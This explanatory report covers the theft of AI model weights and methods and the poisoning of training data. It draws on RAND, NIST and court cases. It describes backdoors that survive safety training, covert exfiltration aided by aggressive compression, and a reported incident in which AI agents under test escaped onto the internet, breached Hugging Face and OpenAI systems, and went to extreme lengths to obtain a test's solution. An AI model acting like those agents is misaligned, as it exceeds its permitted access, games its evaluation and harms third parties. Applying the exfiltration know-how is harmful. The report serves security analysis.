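# Algorithm Theft and Data Poisoning in the Contest for AI Advantage

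## What there is to steal or corrupt in an AI system

Algorithm theft and data poisoning are two ways for a state or a company to gain on a rival in artificial intelligence (AI) by stealing or corrupting the rival's work instead of improving its own. Algorithm theft, as policy writers use the phrase, covers taking a competitor's trained AI models and the know-how behind them. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker wants the victim to keep relying on the corrupted model.

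Modern AI is open to both theft and corruption because of how engineers build it. In machine learning, engineers set up a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers and show it examples, rather than writing out the program's rules themselves. An automatic procedure then changes the numbers little by little until the function's outputs fit the examples. These numbers, called the model's *weights* or parameters, hold its abilities after training and are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run the model.

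### From raw text to a finished model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. It follows the steps developers take to build a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents. Each step is open to different attacks.

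Building a language model begins with collecting a great deal of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data to make the best use of its computing budget. No developer can commission that much writing, so developers scrape it from the public web and then filter out the junk. A spy has much more reason to steal the filtered collection, the filtering rules, and any text the developer licensed or gathered privately than web pages that anyone can read. Data collection is also the easiest stage for a saboteur to reach, because anyone can put up a web page without breaking into the developer's systems. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy one of the domains on the list and change what later downloaders find there.

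In *pre-training*, the model works through this collection, predicting each next token, while the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. A spy inside the developer's network at this stage could copy the training code, the model's design, the notes on failed experiments, and the partly trained weights that engineers save during training. A saboteur with the same access could tamper with the code, but may not need that access, because the code relies on outside software libraries, many of them open source, with contributors the developer has never met.

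*Post-training* turns the base model into a product. Vassilev and colleagues use the example of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Its developers first trained the base model on sample answers of the kind they wanted. They then collected people's comparisons between rival answers and used them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the main model generated answers and was trained on the reward model's scores. Developers now also use reinforcement learning heavily on problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics and code. Post-training datasets are small and high in quality, so a spy who steals one gets a lot of expensive human judgment in a compact form. They may also suit a saboteur, because one bad example makes up a larger share of a small dataset, and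 because developers sometimes gather the data from many people, any of whom could be working for someone else.

Some developers release a model by publishing its weights for anyone to download. The weights are then no longer a secret to steal, though the training data and methods may still be. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an *API* (application programming interface), an online connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Customers don't get the weights, but the answers reveal how the model behaves, and a rival can collect them to train its own model, which is called distillation.

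A saboteur's best opening at release is a freely downloadable model. Many companies build on models that others trained, so an attacker can publish a useful-looking one with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal. Vassilev and colleagues report research in which such backdoors persisted after the downstream user trained the model further, and even after additional safety training.

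Many applications also look up documents or web pages while they compose an answer, so an attacker who alters those pages can mislead a finished model without touching its training. Writers differ on whether this counts as poisoning. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) extends the term to "upstream knowledge repositories" as well as training datasets and pre-trained models. NIST uses a separate term, indirect prompt injection, for attacks through material that a model reads while in use. The narrower sense of poisoning, which excludes these attacks, suits a contest between developers better because a bad document can be deleted, while a model that learned from bad data carries the fault in its weights.

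### Why a model is costly to make and cheap to copy

Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarizes the components of an AI system in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long divided machine learning into these three parts, and Buchanan offered the division to policymakers as a way to think about national power.

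Computing power, data and algorithms have little in common as targets for theft. Computing power, or *compute*, consists of specialised chips and the electricity to run them, and nobody can copy a chip over a network. Data are files, so a spy can copy them, though a large collection takes time to move. Algorithms are the procedures by which a model learns and runs. A new technique that makes training cheaper or the result better (an *algorithmic insight*) may fit on a page of notes, or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs. Developers combine compute, data and algorithms to produce a model's weights, so a thief who takes the weights gets the benefit of compute they never owned.

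Buchanan's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator from 2020, which is now long out of date. Its engineers assembled almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, and trained a model with around 175 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the model's weights take up about 350 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

Making the file is what costs money. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of training data, while producing one token of output afterwards takes about two operations per parameter. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

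- training ≈ 6 × N × D operations
- one token of output ≈ 2 × N operations

Training on D tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as generating 3 × D tokens. For the 520-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, trained on 11 trillion tokens, that is roughly 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or as much as generating 33 trillion tokens. Someone who copies the file avoids all of this computation, as well as the failed experiments, which this figure leaves out.

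*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), observed that significant advances in AI require hardware, but that the finished system is software, which "in some cases could diffuse more easily." The qualifier "in some cases" is right, because a thief still needs chips to run a large model for many users, and a stolen file does not improve by itself.

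The same economics make poisoning expensive to undo. A trained model keeps no record of which weights came from which document, so an engineer cannot simply cut out a bad document's influence. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to make a model forget particular data. They have privacy requests in mind, but a developer with poisoned data would face the same choice. The developer can retrain the model, from scratch or from an earlier saved copy, which removes the data's influence exactly but is expensive. Adjusting the existing weights to approximate that result is cheaper but comes with weaker guarantees.

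### Confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers classify attacks by the property they violate. *Confidentiality* means that only people with the owner's permission can access the information. (NIST calls this "privacy", as machine learning researchers usually do, though most of the security world says "confidentiality".) *Integrity* means that the system and its data remain as the owner intended. According to NIST, an attacker violates integrity by forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. Theft of weights or methods violates confidentiality, while poisoning violates integrity.

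After a theft, the victim's model works as well as it did before, but the victim loses its lead. Theft is easy to miss because nothing disappears. Poisoning doesn't give the attacker a model, so the attacker benefits only by gaining from the victim's failures or by knowing about the hidden flaw and being able to use it. A thief needs to be able to read the developer's files, whereas a saboteur needs to be able to change something, which almost anyone can do when the training data comes from the public web.

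This sorting is imperfect. Security engineers recognise a third property, *availability*, meaning timely and reliable service for users, and Vassilev and colleagues class some poisoning as an attack on it. In a contest between rivals, it is more useful to classify corruption by its purpose. *Model sabotage* makes a model less capable, whereas *model subversion* makes it serve the attacker while it seems to work normally. A subverted model might leak its users' secrets, so an attack on integrity can also breach confidentiality.

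Cryptographers can prove mathematically that some of their schemes are secure under stated conditions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, nobody has comparable proofs for widely used machine learning algorithms, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

### How the two predictions arose

Researchers discovered the first data poisoning attacks in 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and in 2008, against spam filters. Both were natural early targets because they learn partly from what attackers send them.

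The idea reached policy writers about a decade later. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for policymakers, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz warned that malicious actors could subvert learning systems "by poisoning their data during the learning process." They wrote that an attacker could gain access to the training data and subtly change it, or feed bad examples to a system that kept learning from the world. Their example of the second method was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was repeating racist and anti-Semitic language after less than a day on Twitter. Tay is a weak precedent for covert sabotage because it failed publicly.

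Analysts took longer to recognize the threat of model theft. The CNAS analysts who noted that finished AI is software also named data and compute among the likely elements of national power. They recommended protecting intellectual property from theft but did not single out trained models as a target. At the time, AI researchers published widely and put many trained models online for free, so there was less to steal. A companion volume, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), contains neither prediction. It warns instead about spoofing, in which an adversary fools a finished system with deceptive inputs.

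In *A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2020, Buchanan proposed a four-part programme for security scholars, with one part on the weaknesses of learning systems and the data they depend on. The National Security Commission on AI, which the US Congress had created, listed five AI-related threats to the country in *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. One of the five was "manipulating, evading, poisoning, stealing, and biasing AI systems." The commissioners noted that companies and researchers had already documented data poisoning and the replication of models, and they cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. They seem to have worried mainly that adversaries would deceive or disable the AI that Americans were using, and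 less that a rival would catch up by theft.

The catching-up argument depends on where the valuable technology is. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said that much of America's most sensitive technology during the Cold War was in government laboratories, classified programmes and a fairly small group of defence firms. A large share is now in private companies, including the laboratories that build *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time. Feith argued that China's intelligence services therefore have every reason to target these companies. This is a good argument about motive, but it doesn't show how often spies succeed. *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses*, an article in the Australian think tank publication The Strategist, adds that when a company offers its model through a cloud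 interface, a rival may be able to approximate the model by querying it repeatedly, without breaking into the company's network.

By 2026 some writers were treating these threats as current. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asserts that Chinese developers already steal, subvert and sabotage American AI, often with the Communist Party's backing. Hershkovitz, writing for an Israeli security institute, calls data poisoning a major strategic vulnerability and says its power comes from corrupting the material that a system learns from or consults.

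The first of two predictions to test is that spies will try to steal trained models and the methods behind them. Relevant evidence includes court cases, known intrusions, well-supported accusations, and how much the stolen models and methods help whoever takes them.

The claim that poisoned data could impair a rival's ability to build good AI systems is much bolder than the claim that bad data can make a model misbehave. Researchers can test the latter in a laboratory, and Scharre and Horowitz claimed little more than that in 2018. A backdoor that works in an experiment doesn't settle whether an attacker could hold a competitor back. To do so, the attacker would have to cause serious and lasting damage, even though the competitor filters its data, tests its models and keeps earlier versions to return to.

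## Stealing a model's weights

To steal a finished model, a thief must reach the file that holds its weights and then move it out of the developer's systems, which security engineers call *exfiltration*. Reaching the file takes the same hacking and spying that banks and defence firms have long faced. Exfiltration is a more unusual problem because the file may be terabytes in size, and moving it unnoticed may take months.

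### Who could reach the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It divides attacks into five classes of *operational capacity* (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Roughly equal to | Budget | Typical attackers |
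|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals for several months, or an insider with less skill but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
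| OC4 | 100 specialists for a year, with a state's resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists for several years, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but mount OC5 operations against only a handful of targets. A developer's risk therefore depends partly on how much a foreign government wants its model. For each class, RAND also defines the security level a developer would need to stop such an operation.

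The researchers then listed 38 *attack vectors*, or routes to the weights, in nine categories. They scored each attacker class's chance of success on each vector from 1 to 5, in steps of 20 percentage points. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and 5 means more than 80%. The table gives one example from each category.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
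|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Using a known flaw in software that the victim has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Using a coding error in the system that checks permissions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a second, less protected copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
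| AI-specific attacks (5) | Sending a model a prompt that makes its server run the attacker's code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Tapping a communication line | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access (7) | Planting a rigged portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Tampering with outside code that the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

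RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when several more steps remain, so these scores should not be read as the chances of stealing a model. RAND also assumes the victim is an average technology company with ordinary security, and a careful AI developer should do better. But each score describes one attempt, and attackers can try again. The scores are also rough averages of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about everyday hacking but differed widely on physical break-ins, supply chains, human spies, and what the strongest states can do.

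RAND gives amateurs less than a 60% chance of success on every vector. OC2 attackers have at least a 60% chance on two vectors, OC3 attackers on 13, OC4 attackers on 18 and OC5 attackers on 29. The jump at OC3 means that a company with ordinary security is exposed even if no government targets it. Several of the real cases RAND cites support this. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, tricked its way into Microsoft and Nvidia.

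States have advantages that are hard to buy with money alone. One is a supply of *zero-days*, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. RAND gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, so the most expensive would exceed an OC3 group's entire budget. According to RAND, China requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before telling the maker. States can also be more patient. Getting a spy hired by the developer scores 1 for every class up to OC3, but 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

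### Moving a very large file

RAND's researchers expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) examined how much protection size gives. They assume that the thief already controls a server running the model and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot physically remove a drive and must send the file over the network slowly enough to avoid attention. They also assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

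Their model of the theft has two equations. If *p* is the chance that the defender detects the thief on any given day:

- days needed, T = compressed size of the file ÷ covert upload per day
- chance of success = (1 − p)^T

In the second equation, the thief succeeds only by escaping detection every day until the upload is complete. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file that takes 200 days to upload at 10 gigabytes a day. With a 1% daily chance of detection, the thief succeeds about 13% of the time. If the thief can first shrink the file 16-fold, to 125 gigabytes, the upload takes 12.5 days and the chance of success rises to 88%.

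To push that chance back down to 13%, the defender would have to raise the daily chance of detection from 1% to about 15%, or cut the possible upload rate to a sixteenth. Compression matters much less if detection is already poor. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, a thief stealing the full 2 terabytes already succeeds 82% of the time.

Brown and colleagues based their own calculation on a model like OpenAI's GPT-4, assuming 1.8 trillion parameters, 32-fold compression and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. Under the assumptions most favorable to the thief, a service that sends users only text would let the thief covertly upload 0.6 gigabytes a day. Uploading the weights would take about 6,000 days uncompressed and 188 days compressed, so compression raises the chance of success from well under 1% to 83%. A service that also sends images has far more outgoing traffic, which cuts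 the times to about 118 days uncompressed and under four compressed. The kind of service a developer runs can therefore matter as much as compression, which is one reason security proposals include limits on uploads.

The weakest part of the calculation is *p*. The 0.1% figure is an assumption, and Brown and colleagues hold it fixed however much data the thief moves, even though a thief in a hurry would probably be easier to catch.

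### How far the weights will shrink

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, commonly two- or fourfold, by storing each weight less precisely. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to work well and quickly for every customer. A thief can compress the weights more, because the stolen copy only has to be good enough to repair after the transfer, when the thief can spend time and computing power on it.

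Brown and colleagues tested this on two small models from Alibaba's openly available Qwen2 family, with about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They replaced small groups of weights with the nearest match from a shared list, so the file mostly recorded which entries to use. After unpacking the weights, they trained the model further to restore the performance lost in compression, then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

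| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

Repairing the smaller model took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what Alibaba had originally used to train it. This was too little to teach a model much from scratch. When Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, it scored 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve. The restored model's ability therefore came from the compressed file.

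Brown and colleagues' headline claim of 16-fold compression with almost no loss of performance is based on the result at 1.15 bits, although the true ratio is nearer 14. The loss was also larger than the MMLU score suggests. On ordinary web text, the restored model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. A multiple-choice test can miss that kind of damage, and they did not test long reasoning or work as an agent, which account for much of a current frontier model's value.

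The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so it is unclear from this experiment whether its size or the shorter repair training caused the worse result.

The evidence for compression of 100-fold or more is much weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 0.1 bits per parameter (160-fold) while keeping the numerical error in its weights low. They took this as a sign that bigger models are easier to compress. But they lacked the computing resources to test what the compressed model could still do, and a small average error in the weights does not guarantee a working model.

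Compressing a trillion parameters also takes computing work on the victim's own machines, which the equations leave out and the defender might notice. But training a model to resist compression seems to offer little protection so far. When Brown and colleagues tried it, the model became only 3 to 10% harder to compress. A developer would be unwise to treat the full size of the file as a barrier, even if the 160-fold figure proves too high.

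### The record of weight theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND (2024) counted one permanent leak of a leading model, a Meta model that appeared online in 2023, and perhaps a second, a Mistral model that followed in 2024. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its systems.

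A case from October 2026 is closer to theft. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two break-ins that month. According to the company, the first affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as reported in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, described the incomplete models as unfinished model weights.

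The intruders used the kinds of routes RAND had listed. They first entered with Fireworks' internal credentials. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they later reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. Investigators attributed the first intrusion to a financially motivated criminal group. 杨 reports that the attackers wanted access tokens for AI models, which they could resell, so the weights may have been incidental.

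The Fireworks case qualifies the Safety Report's finding but does not overturn it, because none of these accounts lists a frontier developer's model among the losses, and an unfinished model belonging to a business customer is much less valuable.

Other known breaches at leading AI companies did not reach the weights. The Safety Report mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, cites a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging that exposed details of its AI designs. The article argues that spies have most to gain from unreleased models that developers use internally, since these are the most advanced. That motive is plausible, but such a model may be harder to smuggle out than Brown and colleagues' equations suggest, because they assumed a server with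 a great many public users, and an internal model sends much less data to the outside world.

The short public record is only weak evidence that spies have failed. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions last for years before discovery. No one can confidently estimate from this record how often weight theft happens.

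### Hackers with AI

RAND defined its classes by numbers of skilled people and months of work, and AI can now do some of that work. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model for what The Cipher Brief called "a largely automated cyberattack". The group presumably had skilled hackers already, so the case is better evidence that AI saves labour than that it turns novices into experts. A state that can run 100 OC4 operations a year with human staff could run more with AI, and might start attacking some AI developers that were previously too minor to target.

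An accident in July 2026 showed how much AI agents could do without a human hacker. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out an intrusion "end to end". The system reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models.

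The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on an internal hacking evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models found a way onto the open internet and went to "extreme lengths" to obtain the test's solution. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets.

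The agents used skills that a weight thief would need, against a company that stores AI models, although nobody had set out to steal weights. The incident should not have come as a complete surprise, because expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack, as Barry (2026) points out in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an article for the research group Epoch AI.

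OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the models used a substantial amount of computing power, so the result does not establish that any amateur can now mount an OC3 operation. A customer of a commercial model would usually face safeguards and have to pay for the computing power. Those safeguards do not constrain a government with its own models or a gang that runs a downloadable model on its own machines.

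How much AI helps attackers also depends on which hacking skills it has. A model that is good only at exploiting known flaws helps against victims who have not fixed them, but RAND already gave even amateurs a 40 to 60% chance of success against such victims. A model that was much better at finding new flaws would be more disruptive, because it would give small groups the zero-days that now favour states. AI helps much less when an attacker needs to bribe an engineer or get past a guard.

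An AI agent that reaches the weights still has to move them, and hacking faster does not let it upload more data covertly. Defenders can use AI too, as Hugging Face did to detect and analyse most of the July intrusion. If better monitoring raised the daily chance of detection from 1% to 5%, the thief with the 125-gigabyte file would succeed 53% of the time instead of 88%, and a thief with the full 2 terabytes would have almost no chance.

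## Stealing the methods behind a model

A thief who learns how a developer built a model can apply the same techniques to later models, given enough chips and engineers to train them, while one who copies the weights gets only that model. Stealing methods may not require moving a large file either, and upload limits don't stop an engineer from remembering what was said in a meeting. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour's meeting comes to about 9,000 words, or some 50 kilobytes of text. A 2-terabyte file of weights is about 40 million times larger.

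### What counts as a method

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on model weights to cover algorithmic insights, which it defines as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It sorts these insights by the stage at which a developer uses them.

Training insights improve a model's design or how it first learns. The best-known example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A new way of cleaning training data at scale would also count. Post-training insights improve a base model after its main training, usually at low cost. Training a model on people's preferences between answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, was a valuable secret until researchers published it. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use.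 One example is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

The definition leaves out weights and raw datasets, so a method for filtering web text counts as an insight but the filtered text doesn't. It also leaves out common knowledge, such as the standard procedure for calculating how to adjust each weight, unless a company has built it into a private implementation. In practice, stealing weights and stealing insights overlap, because someone who steals the weights can also learn some of the techniques behind them.

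### Why methods leak

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are harder to confine because people need them to do their jobs. The methods end up in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks: its size and complexity, how many people need access to it, the medium that holds it, and whether outsiders can observe it.

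One example is a training recipe, which might cover the mix of data, the settings and the order of steps for training a model. The same recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads. The code may run to thousands of lines, and a thief would probably have to break into a laptop or a code store to get it. The document is shorter, and managers who never touch the code may have copies. The main idea may take only a few sentences, so a thief could get it by asking an engineer the right questions over dinner, even if the code is secure.

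A few sentences describing a method can save a rival from searching in the wrong direction, but its engineers still have to work out the settings and fix whatever goes wrong. Stolen code includes those settings and fixes, although some of it may work only on the victim's systems.

Some insights are much easier than others to detect from a model's behavior. A subtle training trick may leave no obvious sign in a model's answers, so a developer could keep it secret as long as its staff don't reveal it. But once a company sold a model that reasoned at length before answering, rivals knew that such models were possible and could start trying to reproduce them.

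Bulkier insights are easier to defend, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how easy an insight is to defend and how valuable it is. Experts at their workshop said that an idea like the transformer's could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. That example benefits from hindsight, because an eavesdropper at the time would have needed to know which of the many ideas researchers were trying would matter.

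### Forty-four routes

The RAND researchers held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to find out how a thief might obtain an insight. Twenty experts with backgrounds in AI research, safety, hardware and security took part, ten of them remotely. The researchers combined the experts' input with a review of published work and listed 44 attack vectors, in the same nine categories that RAND had used for attacks on model weights.

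| Category | Routes to weights (2024) | Routes to methods (2026) | New for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 2 | |
| Bypassing access control | 3 | 2 | |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Poisoning data so that a model leaks methods |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Former employees; drawing out information in conversation |
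| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Surveillance from outside or inside the building |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 | Looking over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | |
| Total | 38 | 44 | |

The researchers mark only six vectors as new. Much of the change within categories therefore comes from splitting, merging or moving old ones. All six new vectors make sense because a thief can steal a method by seeing or hearing it, or by having a model reveal it. A photograph of a screen could contain an entire algorithmic insight, though it is almost useless to someone who wants a terabyte of weights.

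Spying through people worried the workshop's participants most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the experts rated human routes, along with other weaknesses in staff and procedures, as highly feasible for all five of RAND's attacker classes. The routes they describe as open to everyone include exposed passwords, badly configured systems, employees who fall for a trick, former employees, and tampered open-source software. These mostly depend on carelessness, so the rating doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2024 study, which gave amateurs little chance of bribing an employee. An amateur who can't run a spy inside a company for years might still meet a researcher at a conference who talks too much.

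Former employees are an awkward case for a developer because much of what they take with them is ordinary skill. An engineer who joins a rival remembers which experiments failed and may help the new employer avoid repeating them, even if the engineer copied no files.

The researchers also list a risk from the developer's own AI tools. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal a restricted technique to an employee who isn't permitted to see it. This risk is more pressing now than when the workshop met, because developers now give AI agents a large share of their research work.

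These ratings are the judgement of a small group of experts. According to the methods chapter, participants judged whether each attack vector was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score means the experts agreed that an attack could work. It doesn't measure how often such attacks happen or how much a thief would learn from one. The researchers chose not to estimate the damage from losing any particular insight, and they describe their list as incomplete.

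### Linwei Ding and Google

Court records describe one insider's case in more detail. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes the thefts that prosecutors accused him of and a jury later convicted him of.

According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He first copied their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files contained seven categories of trade secrets. Three covered Google's own AI chips, the machines built from them and the software that manages them. Two covered its systems based on another company's graphics chips, and two covered a custom network card and its software.

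Ding took know-how for turning thousands of chips into a supercomputer that can train large models. None of the seven categories covers a model's weights or a recipe for training one. The know-how fits RAND's definition only in part, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat computing power as a separate input but count techniques for running models more efficiently as insights.

Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software to coordinate AI chips. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

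Google had guards, badge readers, activity logs and a system that monitored data transfers. It restricted the secrets to employees who needed them for their jobs, and Ding was one of those employees. In December 2023 Google caught him uploading more files while he was in China. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted all such material, and didn't mention the earlier uploads. While Ding was away, a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google building on three days, so that he appeared to be at work.

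Investigators discovered the main theft only around 29 December, after Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. They then searched his network history, where nobody had previously looked for evidence of the theft, and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier.

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer had told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

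In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, overturning the earlier verdicts. Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that prosecutors didn't have to prove that a government had sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News, but they did have to prove that Ding intended or knew that it would benefit a foreign government or its agents. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling that there was no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give it trade secrets. By late 2023, the judge wrote, the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

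The dates in the indictment help explain why the espionage case is weak. Prosecutors pointed to a presentation that cited Chinese AI policy, an application to a state-sponsored talent programme, and a memo about selling services to state bodies. All three date from November and December 2023, but the charged thefts had ended that April. The application is therefore poor evidence of what Ding intended when he copied the files, even though he promised in it to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure.

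On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is appealing the theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

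Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still took 19 months to discover it, and would presumably have more trouble catching a disciplined spy who did not advertise a new company at a conference.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Whereas Ding copied documents, a case that began in autumn 2026 involves an alleged attempt to record conversations. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It was installed around 28 September, according to the criminal complaint as described by Kanchwala (2026) in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. The Justice Department says the room regularly hosted discussions of proprietary research, product plans and dealings with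 governments.

US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer on OpenAI's product team, on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that he was not authorized to enter the room, that cameras showed him near it on several dates, and that he had used a workplace tool to ask where executives met. They also say he went in on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag the same day.

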